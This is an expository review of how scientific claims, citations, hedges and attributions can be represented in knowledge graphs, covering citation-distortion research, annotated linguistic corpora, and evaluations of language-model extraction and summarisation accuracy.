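Counting the papers that agree with a claim can mislead if most of them only cite one another. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres contain abnormal amounts of β amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them, and traced every chain of citations.

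| | Supporting the claim | Critical of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of citations | 220,553 | 28 |
| Individual citations | 636 | 21 |
| Papers with original data | 4 | 6 |

More of the papers with original data weakened or contradicted the claim than supported it, although either count of citations makes it look extremely well supported. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. Of these patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had no more than five each, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

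Authors mostly ignored the critical data. Of 214 citations to papers with original data, 94% went to the four supportive papers. Reviews increased this imbalance, because every paper that cites a review adds new citation chains through it. One review with no original data was on 63% of all chains.

Some authors also misreported what they cited. One study found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, which eventually produced 7,848 supportive citation chains.

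Greenberg studied what researchers believed about one claim, not whether the claim was true. A single claim cannot show how common the problem is. Readers could also reasonably disagree about what some of the papers meant. A second researcher checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including every paper that had original data.

A graph can show this pattern if it uses different links for citing a claim and testing it. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* provides a "cites" relation, which records that one paper cites another without implying that either tested anything. "Supports" and "opposes" links can then run only from data to claims. A query for evidence about β amyloid would return the ten papers with original data, however often anyone had cited them. If the graph also recorded which laboratory produced the data, a user could see that all the support came from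 one laboratory.

The same graph could detect citations to papers that don't address the claim they are cited for. Greenberg found that nine of the 37 citations for a related claim, that β amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear, were to papers that contained no statement about it. Clark and colleagues, who discuss Greenberg's findings, suggest that a program could use a network of micropublications to trace each claim back to the data and methods that are supposed to support it.

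This works only if someone has worked out which papers contain relevant data, which Greenberg did by reading them closely. (Language models can now label whether a citation supports or disputes a claim, with varying accuracy.) The graph also misses some copying. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* discusses authors who learn about a study from another paper but cite only the original. If that other paper distorted the study, the graph would show a direct citation to the original data and would not show where the mistake came from.

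### Retractions and conflicting sources

According to Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues, the Retraction Watch Database grew 26% in 2025 and listed more than 63,000 articles by early 2026. If Chen's paper were retracted and its claims were deleted from the graph, Ortiz's objection would point to nothing, and nobody could find the other claims that had relied on Chen's.

The graph should keep the claims and record the retraction as a further claim, with a holder, a date and a reason. The nanopublication network already keeps retracted entries readable. The reason matters because fabricated data would remove the support for Chen's finding, while retracting a second copy that the journal had published by accident would cast no doubt on the data. Neither retraction would show that drug D doesn't work or affect Diaz's study.

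Most conflicts between sources involve no retraction. Menotti and colleagues, whose extended nanopublications list the sources for and against a claim, designed an ontology called PROV-K to record such conflicts. It can record that a claim is unreliable because of either insufficient evidence or contrasting evidence. A user can then tell a claim that few people have studied from one that researchers disagree about.

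For example, the program behind CoreKB, a database of genes and cancers, estimates how likely a gene is to be an oncogene, a tumour suppressor or just a biomarker for a given cancer. It counts the evidence as consistent only if the probabilities of the two most likely classes differ by more than 0.4. Suppose a gene gets 0.6 for oncogene, 0.3 for tumour suppressor and 0.1 for biomarker. The difference is 0.3, so the claim that the gene is an oncogene fails the test. PROV-K can store that score and the threshold along with the verdict.

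PROV-K's links for supporting and conflicting evidence point to sentences, not studies. A sentence that repeats an earlier result could therefore count as further support, which is the mistake Greenberg warns about. PROV-K also records which document each claim or sentence came from, so a careful user could check for such repetition.

### Who should decide what to trust?

PROV-K stores the creator's truth value for a claim separately from the values that other people or programs assign. Menotti and colleagues had three language models assess 45,649 CoreKB claims and recorded which claims each model judged trustworthy. The graph can store these judgements without treating any of them as correct.

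Users should arguably make the final judgement, because their needs differ. A doctor choosing a treatment might want only claims that several randomised trials support, while a researcher looking for a project might prefer claims still in dispute. In the gene example, a user who considers the threshold of 0.4 too strict can apply 0.2 to the stored score and accept the claim, which would be impossible if the database had kept only the verdict "unreliable".

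*GroundWork* makes a similar separation. The claims and links extracted from documents stay fixed during an analysis, and the analyst's judgements go into a second graph. Two analysts can then reach different conclusions from the same record without overwriting each other's work.

The main objection is that many users have neither the time nor the expertise to weigh a dozen conflicting studies. Maintainers also can't avoid judgement altogether, since they decide which papers to include and whether an objection counts as rebutting or undercutting. They could publish a dated default verdict on each disputed claim, with themselves recorded as its holder. A doctor in a hurry could rely on it, and a user who disagreed could ignore it and still have all the evidence.

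## What must a reader recover from a hedged or attributed sentence?

Before a graph can record that Ortiz's argument undercuts Chen's finding, a person or program has to read the sentence correctly. For each statement, the reader needs to know who holds it, how firmly, whether they affirm or deny it, and what kind of evidence they offer. The reader also needs to know which words each hedge or "not" applies to.

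Linguists have studied these elements by building annotated corpora, which are collections of text labelled by hand. Researchers use the labels to train and test extraction programs.

### Who holds the claim?

A sentence can attribute a claim without naming its holder. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, quote a sentence in which IL-1, a signalling molecule in the immune system, "has been reported to contribute to Th17 differentiation in mouse and man". The clause doesn't show who reported this or whether the writer agrees. Farkas and colleagues treat it as factual because their labels for scientific papers mark hedges but not who holds a claim. A program that followed those labels would record the claim as fact and lose the attribution.

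Saurí and Pustejovsky, in *From structure to interpretation*, describe a corpus that does record holders. FactBank consists of 208 news documents, in which annotators labelled 8,837 events, meaning situations that the text describes. One sentence reads: "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy." FactBank gives three separate answers to whether everything was OK:

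- According to the G-7 leaders, as Izvestiya describes them, it certainly was.
- According to Izvestiya, as the author describes it, it certainly was not.
- The author takes no position.

People who pretend something is true do not believe it, so the first answer reflects what the leaders said in public. FactBank records each holder of a view as a chain, such as "the G-7 leaders, according to Izvestiya, according to the author", because readers know the leaders' position only through Izvestiya and the author.

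In *Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation*, Thompson, Nawaz and colleagues (2011) recorded much less about holders. They labelled 36,858 events in 1,000 biomedical abstracts from the GENIA corpus, but their "source" label has only two values, the current study or another one. It would separate Rao's own results from those Rao cites, but wouldn't show whether a cited result was Chen's or Ortiz's.

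### How firm is the claim, and is it positive or negative?

*The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) contains the claim that a cancer-causing protein "probably affects cell survival rather than cell growth". "Probably" is stronger than "may" but weaker than a plain statement. FactBank therefore has three levels of certainty (certain, probable and possible), each of which can be positive or negative. It also has labels for holders who have not committed themselves.

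To separate "probable" from "possible", FactBank's annotators checked whether a writer could add the opposite claim with "probably" in it:

- "Confounding may explain the finding, but it probably doesn't" makes sense, so "may" expresses a possibility.
- "Confounding probably explains the finding, but it probably doesn't" is a contradiction, so "probably" expresses something stronger.

Thompson and colleagues also use three levels, but theirs combine doubt with frequency. The middle level covers "probably" and "suggest" as well as "often", and its most common marker is "can". "Drug D probably causes headaches" and "drug D often causes headaches" would get the same certainty label, although only the first writer is unsure. A claim graph should record doubt and frequency separately.

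Readers can also misread polarity. One GENIA abstract reports that certain changes to a receptor "had no significant influence" on what it binds. One annotator labelled this as denying a strong influence. Thompson and colleagues count it as affirming a weak influence, because "no" applies to "significant". A statistician might prefer a third reading, that the experiment failed to show an influence.

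### What kind of evidence is behind it?

Another GENIA abstract contains the sentence "This study demonstrates that GC act as a primary inducer of sialoadhesin expression." GC stands for glucocorticoids, a class of steroid hormones, and sialoadhesin is a protein on immune cells. The label here is "analysis", which means the authors are interpreting results. Other labels cover direct observations, established facts, methods and questions under investigation.

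A program can combine these labels to find new knowledge. Thompson and colleagues count a statement as new if it comes from the current study, is an observation or an analysis, and has no hedge. By this rule, 43.4% of the events in the corpus are new knowledge. But the labels do not show how good the evidence is, since a randomised trial and a test on cells in a dish would both count as observations.

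*Extracting Fine-Grained Knowledge Graphs of Scientific Claims* (Magnusson and Friedman, 2021) presents a more detailed scheme. Its corpus, SciClaim, has 901 sentences, mostly from papers in medicine and social science, and 12,738 labels, or about 14 per sentence. One type of node marks evidence, such as "our SEIR model" (a standard kind of epidemic model), and another marks the status of a claim, such as "predicted". The scheme has no type for holders, and its evidence type covers only support, so Ortiz's objection would be hard to represent.

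In a test on 100 sentences, Magnusson and Friedman's program found 93% of the evidence phrases but only 72% of the status words, which show whether a claim is a hypothesis, an assumption or an observation. That was its lowest result for any type of node. A program that misses "predicted" could enter a prediction in a graph as if it were a result.

### Which words does a hedge apply to?

The sentence about IL-1 adds that researchers don't yet know whether treatments targeting IL-1 would affect another molecule, IL-17, in rheumatoid arthritis. Only this second part is uncertain, so a program that marked the whole sentence as doubtful would lose a usable report about mice and humans. *Identification of research hypotheses and new knowledge from scientific literature* points out that a single sentence can contain several associations, each with its own hedge, polarity and novelty.

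The BioScope corpus contains more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Annotators marked the smallest cue that expressed each hedge or negation, and the largest stretch of text it affected, called its scope. A list of cue words would not have been enough to identify hedges and negations, because "or" signals uncertainty in fewer than 9% of its uses in the scientific abstracts, and "cannot be excluded" contains a "not" but expresses a possibility.

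A correctly marked hedge scope can still contain statements that are not hedged. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compared BioScope with GENIA's original labels on 8,942 sentences that appear in both. BioScope's hedge scopes covered 5,056 events, but GENIA labelled only 1,295 of those as probable.

In one of the sentences, the authors suggest that changes in the protein AP-1 are a key mechanism for increasing a gene's activity. They are unsure of the mechanism, but not of the increase. The scope of "suggest" covers six events, but GENIA marks only two of them as probable. In a sample of events that only BioScope marked as hedged or negated, 68% of the mismatches came from events inside other events, as in this sentence.

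The drug D sentence has the same structure. "Chen's finding" is within the scope of Ortiz's "may", but nobody doubts that Chen reported it, so the earlier encodings attached the "may" only to Ortiz's argument.

The CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition that 23 teams entered, tested how well programs could find hedges. Farkas and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). On 15 biomedical papers, the best F1 scores were:

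- 86.4 for identifying sentences that contain a hedge
- 81.3 for identifying the exact cue
- 57.3 for identifying the exact cue and its exact scope

A program could thus usually tell that something in a sentence was uncertain, but often could not tell exactly what.

### How far do human readers agree?

Two of the projects report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

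κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. BioScope reports the F1 score of one annotator's labels against the other's.

| What the annotators marked | Corpus | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Words that introduce a holder | FactBank | κ = 0.88 |
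| The holder | FactBank | κ = 0.95 |
| Certainty and polarity, for each holder | FactBank | κ = 0.82 |
| Current study or another one | GENIA | κ = 0.88 |
| Certainty | GENIA | κ = 0.86 |
| Polarity | GENIA | κ = 0.93 |
| Kind of statement | GENIA | κ = 0.84 |
| Hedge cues in full papers | BioScope | F1 = 77.6 |
| Scope of hedges in full papers | BioScope | F1 = 62.5 |
| Scope of negations in full papers | BioScope | F1 = 70.9 |

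The 0.95 figure for holders was easier to reach because annotators chose from a list of candidates in the same sentence, after other people had corrected the labels from the previous step. It also helped that the texts were news, where reporters often name their sources.

The kappa of 0.86 for certainty in GENIA also has to be interpreted in light of how rare hedges are. About 92% of the events have no hedge, so two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 85% of the time. A kappa of 0.86 then corresponds to agreement on about 98% of events. The remaining 2% is about a quarter of the size of the 8% that have a hedge.

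When annotators labeled the kind of statement, they had particular trouble separating observations from established facts. Both can be written in the present tense with no cue, as in "protein A binds protein B", so readers may need other sentences or knowledge of biology to tell them apart.

How well annotators agree on a sentence's certainty depends heavily on their guidelines. Saurí and Pustejovsky mention an earlier project with five levels of certainty, where kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.41 with stricter instructions. They also found that about two-thirds of the FactBank disagreements they examined came from real ambiguity. The sentence "Ortiz distrusts Chen's study, which included mostly mild cases" is ambiguous because the writer may be asserting that the cases were mostly mild or only reporting Ortiz's view.

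Such disagreement limits what a program can score, because no answer can match both annotators, but the limit is not strict. In BioScope, a chief annotator settled the disagreements. For hedge scopes in full papers, one of the two original annotators matched the final version with an F1 of 89.7 and the other with 66.7. A program could therefore beat the 62.5 in the table by learning the chief annotator's conventions, without necessarily understanding the sentences better.

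SciClaim has no agreement score. Magnusson and Friedman considered exact matching useless for measuring agreement because small choices, such as whether to include "the" in a phrase, affect the boundaries of many other labels. The annotators instead discussed and relabelled 250 examples until they agreed. This probably made the labels more consistent, but there is no estimate of how often independent readers would differ.

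### Events inside other events

*Overview of BioNLP'09 Shared Task on Event Extraction* (Kim, Ohta and colleagues, 2009) reports results from 24 teams in a competition that tested how well programs could extract nested structures. The organisers supplied the names of the proteins in each abstract, and the programs had to identify what happened to those proteins.

Simple events, such as the production of a protein, involve one protein each. Binding events can involve several. Regulation events, in which one thing affects another, can take a whole event as their cause or object. In the phrase "LPS-induced NF-kappaB activation", for example, a bacterial molecule (LPS) induces an event, the activation of a protein. These were the F1 scores of the three teams with the best overall results:

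| Team | Simple events | Binding | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTurku | 70.2 | 44.4 | 40.1 |
| JULIELab | 68.4 | 41.2 | 34.6 |
| ConcordU | 61.8 | 27.2 | 35.4 |

All three did much worse on regulation than on simple events. Nesting probably explains only part of the gap, because binding events, which contain no other events, were also difficult. Finding several participants is hard even without nesting. Regulation events also differ from nested claims, because they describe one process affecting another and have no holder. A separate, optional task covered hedges and negation.

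These scores show what was difficult for earlier programs, but they don't measure how accurate extraction is today. Most teams in 2009 and 2010 combined dictionaries or hand-written rules with statistical classifiers trained on labelled examples. By 2021, Magnusson and Friedman had further trained SciBERT, a neural language model specialised in scientific text, on their own labels. General-purpose language models have since largely replaced such systems and can attempt the task from written instructions alone.

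### Why are nested claims harder to extract?

One reason is that a word like "indicated" can be far from a claim it applies to. A GENIA abstract reports that laboratory tests "indicated" that a compound prevented two proteins from binding to DNA and activated the binding of a third. "Indicated" applies to both results, but about 30 words separate it from "activated", mostly because of a long description of the cells. Thompson and colleagues' biologist annotator often missed such connections, while their linguist annotator normally found them.

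The holder may also be named outside the sentence. A paper might introduce Ortiz once and then write "they argue" or "this objection". If the sentence gives only a citation number, a program needs the reference list to find the name, and a citation to three papers does not show which made the claim. GENIA hardly tests this, because it consists of abstracts, where journals often do not allow citations.

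Sometimes the text does not say who holds a claim. One abstract says that certain receptors "are traditionally considered to be responsible for" activating white blood cells. GENIA labels the event as probable, while BioScope does not mark it as a hedge. In their 2011 comparison, Vincze and colleagues argue that the phrase omits the source of the opinion but does not make the event uncertain. A graph could record the claim as having an unnamed holder, which would be more accurate than adding "may" or asserting the claim.

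Finally, errors accumulate. To record the drug D sentence correctly, a program has to get four statements right. If it gets each one right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all four right 66% of the time (0.9⁴). At 70% per statement, this falls to 24%. The real figures could be higher, because errors tend to cluster in confusing sentences. But a single mistake about an inner statement can make the outer ones wrong too. If a program attributes the finding to Diaz instead of Chen, the graph will show Ortiz criticising the wrong study and Rao defending it, even if the program interpreted both of their arguments correctly.

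## How accurately do language models turn papers into graphs of claims?

When current systems store a claim with a passage from a paper, the passage usually supports the claim. Researchers test this ability most often. They know much less about whether the systems correctly identify who holds a claim or keep its hedges, because tests rarely check for either.

### From a PDF to a graph

Suppose a review article contains the sentence about drug D, in which Rao rejects Ortiz's argument that confounding may explain Chen's finding. A typical pipeline would process the review like this:

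1. **Split the document.** Software converts the PDF to text and divides it into sections, paragraphs and sentences.
2. **Resolve citations.** A program matches "Ortiz (2023)", or a number in brackets, to an entry in the reference list and then to a paper in the collection.
3. **Extract claims.** A language model reads each passage and fills in a fixed form, usually in JSON, a text format for labelled data.
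4. **Type the links.** The model chooses a label for each link from a list, such as "supports" or "critique".
5. **Attach a quotation.** The model copies the words it relied on, and a program checks that they appear in the paper.
6. **Validate.** A program checks the types against the schema. A second call to a model may then ask whether the quotation supports the claim.

*Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) uses the first four steps to build a "typed claim network" of 8,260 claims from 127 papers about labelling objects in 3D scans. A program collects every paragraph in which one paper cites another. The model Qwen3-Max then writes a claim for each paragraph and labels the citing paper's stance (critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral) and attitude (positive, negative or neutral).

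For the review's citation of Chen, the model might return something like this invented example:

```
{
  "source":   "Review 2026",
  "target":   "Chen 2021",
  "claim":    "Confounding may explain the finding that drug D lowers mortality.",
  "stance":   ["critique"],
  "attitude": "negative"
}
```

The entry is in the correct format and keeps the word "may", but it attributes the criticism of Chen to the review, which only reported it from Ortiz. The form has no field for a third party. The model could output "neutral" instead, but then the stance label would not show that anyone had criticised Chen.

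If the network also includes Ortiz's and Rao's own papers, it can record that Rao's paper criticises Ortiz's and that Ortiz's criticises Chen's. However, these links connect whole papers. If Ortiz's paper makes ten claims, a program cannot tell from the link which one Rao rejects, so the format cannot properly represent a claim about a claim.

### Finding the claims and their evidence

Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Validate Science?*, tested the extraction step with a benchmark called CLAIM-BENCH. Annotators marked claims and the evidence for them in 100 AI papers, and six models tried to find the same passages. The scores are F1, calculated from precision P and recall R:

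F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if annotators marked ten claims and a model returned 12, of which eight matched, precision would be 67%, recall 80% and F1 0.73. These were the best scores each model achieved with any method:

| Model | F1 for claims | F1 for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini (experimental version) | 0.54 | 0.40 |
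| Phi-3.5 MoE | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| One annotator against another | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The last row comes from 30 papers that a different set of annotators marked again. The models scored well below that level, especially on evidence, which is often far from the claim it supports. These models are several generations old, so newer ones would probably do better.

Javaji and colleagues compared three methods of extracting claims, evidence and conclusions from papers. In the single-pass method, the model extracted everything at once. In the three-pass method, it found the claims, then the evidence, then the conclusions. In the one-by-one method, it searched the paper again for each claim. Recall fell as papers got longer with the single-pass method, but fell less with the other two methods. Claude returned 639 pairs of claims and evidence with the one-by-one method, compared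 with 174 with three passes, but many of the extra pairs were probably wrong, and the one-by-one method took much longer.

CLAIM-BENCH's format gives each claim a type, a location and an exact quotation, and each piece of evidence a strength and a list of limitations. The format treats every claim as the paper's own, so it has no field for the holder. A model could extract "confounding may explain Chen's finding" from Ortiz's paper, but only as a string of text. A person would recognise this as a claim about a claim, but the format has no link that a program could follow to Chen's finding.

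### Choosing the right link

People often agree that a sentence makes a claim but disagree about which relation it expresses. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators labelled 60 sentences. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 on whether a sentence contained a claim but only 0.46 on the relation. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In one sentence, one kind of linguistic information "complements well with" another. One annotator entered "complements" as a new relation, while the other two chose "is-suited-for" and "is-comparable-to" from the list.

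Broader labels should make the task easier. Ding and colleagues have only four stances, and to test them the paper's first author labelled 150 passages by hand. Comparing the model's labels with the author's gave these results:

| Stance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 0.891 | 0.976 | 0.932 |
| Benchmark | 0.875 | 0.921 | 0.897 |
| Adoption | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.873 |
| Neutral | 0.975 | 0.780 | 0.867 |

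The average of the four F1 scores, called macro-F1, is 0.892. It gives every label equal weight, so a model cannot get a high score just by handling the common labels well. This matters here because only 723 of the 8,260 claims are critiques. The model's main mistake was labelling passages as evaluative when the author considered them neutral, which it did for 11 of 50 such passages.

Only the author and the model labelled the passages, and both worked from the same instructions, so an independent reader might have agreed with the model less often. On SciCite, an older collection of labelled citations, the model matched the existing labels about 70% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.5. SciCite was a less suitable test because it consists of single sentences from other fields, while the pipeline was designed for whole paragraphs.

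*AskChem* (Yan, Martiniani and colleagues, 2026) links individual claims instead of papers. It holds 2.4 million claims from 147,000 chemistry papers and 171,342 links between claims, with types such as "supports", "contradicts", "extends" and "derives from". An author with expertise in the field checked 148 links and set aside two that were impossible to decide. The type was right for 143 of the other 146, or 97.9%.

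This measures precision but not recall. Each link connects two claims, so 171,342 links can involve at most 342,684 claims, or about one in seven. The other claims have no recorded support or opposition, and a user cannot tell whether the pipeline missed it or the papers contain none.

Links between claims allow nesting to any depth. If AskChem covered medicine, it could link Ortiz's claim to Chen's and Rao's to Ortiz's. But "contradicts", the closest label for the link between Ortiz's claim and Chen's, would be misleading, because Ortiz disputes Chen's inference from the data without denying that the drug works.

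### Traceable and correct are different things

Every claim in AskChem comes with a quotation and a DOI, the permanent identifier of a paper. Yan and colleagues are careful to note that this makes a claim traceable but does not prove that the system interpreted the source correctly. Suppose the system reads the review and stores:

- **Claim:** drug D lowers mortality
- **Source:** the review
- **Quotation:** "Chen's (2021) finding that drug D lowers mortality"

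The quotation is genuine, so the entry would pass a check for invented text. But the entry credits the claim to the review instead of Chen, and omits Ortiz's objection and Rao's reply. A longer quotation could help a careful reader notice these errors, but a program that queries only the claim would still miss them.

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, measured traceability and correctness separately. A model extracted 39,964 triples from 2,000 climate papers, each with a supporting passage, and the triples then went through three checks:

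| Check | Triples removed | Share of remaining triples that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.05% |
| Do the types fit the schema? | 11,050 | 94.29% |
| Does the passage appear in the paper? | 1,014 | 94.72% |
| Does the passage support the triple? | 4,573 | 98.96% |

Only the last check made the triples much more accurate. Without the second check, the graph would have included another 845 triples whose quoted passages the program could not find in the paper, but 98.96% of the triples in the graph would still have been correct. A triple can therefore be correct even if its quotation can't be traced.

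The schema check removed more than a quarter of the triples. Of the removed triples, 93.4% were correct according to the text but didn't fit the schema. A schema without links between claims could discard a correctly extracted objection for the same reason.

The percentages in the table come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether each passage supported its triple. To check its judgments, Acharya and colleagues had three people judge 1,000 triples too. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.640 to 0.700 between Gemini and each person, and 0.616 to 0.689 between the people.

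These values look low considering that the two people who disagreed most still agreed on 94.6% of triples. The reason is that nearly all the triples were correct, so random answers in the same proportions would have agreed about 85.9% of the time:

κ = (0.946 − 0.859) / (1 − 0.859) ≈ 0.62

Gemini therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A majority of annotators also judged 625 of the 631 sampled triples that passed all three checks (99.0%) to be correct, which supports the final accuracy figure.

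But the annotators answered a narrow question. A passage that reports Chen's finding can support (drug D, lowers, mortality) even if the next sentence disputes the finding. The climate graph's triples connect things such as a climate model and its components, and a triple cannot be the subject or object of another triple. A graph of drug trials with the same design could store the claim that drug D lowers mortality, but not that Chen reported it or that someone disputed it.

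A more precise system can also find fewer correct relations. On 25 papers, Acharya and colleagues' pipeline produced 637 triples, of which 592 (93%) were correct. An earlier system, ClimateIE, produced 5,729 triples, of which 4,297 (75%) were correct. The newer pipeline is better for a graph that people will consult without checking, but someone who wants every mention of a climate model might prefer the older one. Acharya and colleagues did not measure what share of a paper's relations their pipeline missed, but it recovered 90% of the items, such as models and experiments, that authors had listed for their own papers and that appeared in the text.

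*Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger graph of about 1.4 billion claims, extracted by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and linked to their premises and reasoning. A language model compared 3,904 extracted items with the original papers, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged as wrong. They confirmed errors in 0.97% of the items. The true rate may be higher, because nobody reviewed the items that the model had passed. The audit also did not look for omissions, such as missing objections.

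Huang and colleagues' system rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then identifies it by its wording, type and parameters, but not by who holds it. If Chen's paper and the review both yield "drug D lowers mortality", the system merges the two claims into one node with two sources. Someone counting sources could then mistake the review's report of Chen's finding for independent support, the kind of error Greenberg documented for β amyloid.

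A better-designed format can prevent some of these errors. *From Papers to Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts information about flexible sensors from 13,689 papers. Its format has separate fields for demonstrated uses and uses that are only proposed, so a proposal need not be recorded as a fact. It also leaves missing information blank instead of having the model fill it in.

Even so, whole chains are much harder to get right than their parts. Each complete entry is a chain connecting a material, a sensor, a signal and an application. The full pipeline got 88% of the individual terms right but only 74% of the complete chains. Without the verification step, it got 43% of the chains right. The drug D sentence, with its four linked statements, would be hard for the same reason.

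Systems that write reports instead of building graphs can also make statements that are traceable to a source but not correct. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the cited statements less reliably. When the models searched more, support for the statements got worse, while the links remained just as likely to work and be relevant.

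### Do the graphs produce better answers?

Ding and colleagues compared their network with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a model. Adding claims from the network to the model's prompt made no measurable difference. They then used the claims as extra search queries, to find passages that a search using only the original question would have missed. GPT-4o judged the answers to 15 questions in three separate runs. The answers produced with the network won 24 comparisons, lost 14 and tied seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143).

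The network was more useful for reports on how other researchers had received a paper. For ten papers, again with three runs, its reports won 19 comparisons against ordinary RAG, lost ten and tied one. The overall difference was still not statistically significant, but the difference in how much information the reports contained for their length was. The network's reports contained more for their length in 23 comparisons and less in three. Ordinary search often returned a paper's description of its own work, while the network returned only what others had written about it.

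GraphRAG was a stronger competitor. It builds a graph of the things a collection mentions and summarises clusters of them in advance. On six papers, GraphRAG and the claim network each won three times overall, but GraphRAG drew on more diverse sources every time. It also cost about 400 yuan, compared with 20 for the claim network. Six papers are too few to settle which is better, and the same model judged every comparison.

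Researchers can also use the network to answer questions they could not answer with a text search, such as which paper has been criticised most. The two most criticised papers were PointNet++ and PointNet, which were also among the most influential of their kind. Researchers criticise the methods they use, so a long list of critiques is not a sign of a bad paper. Ding and colleagues did not test the accuracy of these rankings.

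AskChem's evaluation used 30 questions whose answers are spread across several chemistry papers. When GPT-5.5 answered from memory, 88.3% of the DOIs it cited existed. With AskChem, all of them did, and the cited papers were more relevant. However, GPT-5.5's answers with AskChem contained slightly fewer figures with citations than its answers from memory, and far fewer than those of Edison Scientific, a commercial research agent. The evaluation did not check every statement against its source, so it mainly shows that AskChem prevents invented references.

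### How much do models lose when they condense a paper?

A model that extracts a claim also has to shorten it, which creates an opportunity to drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- A finding about particular patients became a general statement.
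- A past-tense result moved into the present tense.
- A description became a recommendation.

One study found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were receiving certain other treatments. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the length of the study and the comparison with a placebo. The same kind of summary would turn Chen's finding about 10 mg in patients over 65 into a claim about drug D in general.

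The table shows how often the newer models introduced a broader conclusion when they summarised 100 medical abstracts:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models, though not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more likely to state a paper's conclusions too broadly. The models rarely stated them too narrowly. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full medical articles by models and by experts, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

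Some of these changes seem harmless. A study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would draw a different conclusion. But the same standard is a problem for knowledge graphs. The triple (drug D, lowers, mortality) is in the present tense and mentions no particular patients, so it would count as an overgeneralisation even if the model had read Chen's paper perfectly. To avoid this, the graph has to store the age group and dose as well.

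Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite scientific findings as news and to paraphrase sentences from chest X-ray reports. In one example, a report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause. These are the results for the largest models tested:

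| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-rays: more certain | X-rays: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Most models exaggerated certainty more often than they reduced it, but GPT-5.4 did the reverse in the news task. News writing encourages bold statements, so the percentages from that task are probably higher than they would be in extraction. Smaller models that rewrote or summarised whole academic abstracts changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the findings, and increased it at least three times as often as they reduced it.

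The exact percentages depend on the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. People agreed only weakly about which of two texts sounded more certain (alpha of about 0.25), though the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did. Errors can build up if a pipeline rewrites a claim more than once. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

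Some hedges may disappear before a pipeline reads the paper, and the pipeline cannot recover doubts that the paper doesn't express. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. Authors may be using models that remove hedges, but the comparison cannot rule out other causes.

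Models can omit a claim's holder, the person or group making it, as well as its hedges. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example based on several articles about a drug recall. The company said that an impurity had come from an outside supplier, while investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced it to the company's plant in Ohio. A model's summary mentioned only "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier". It left out the FDA's account and didn't attribute the supplier explanation to the company. One example cannot show how often this happens, and neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Belem and colleagues counted omitted holders.

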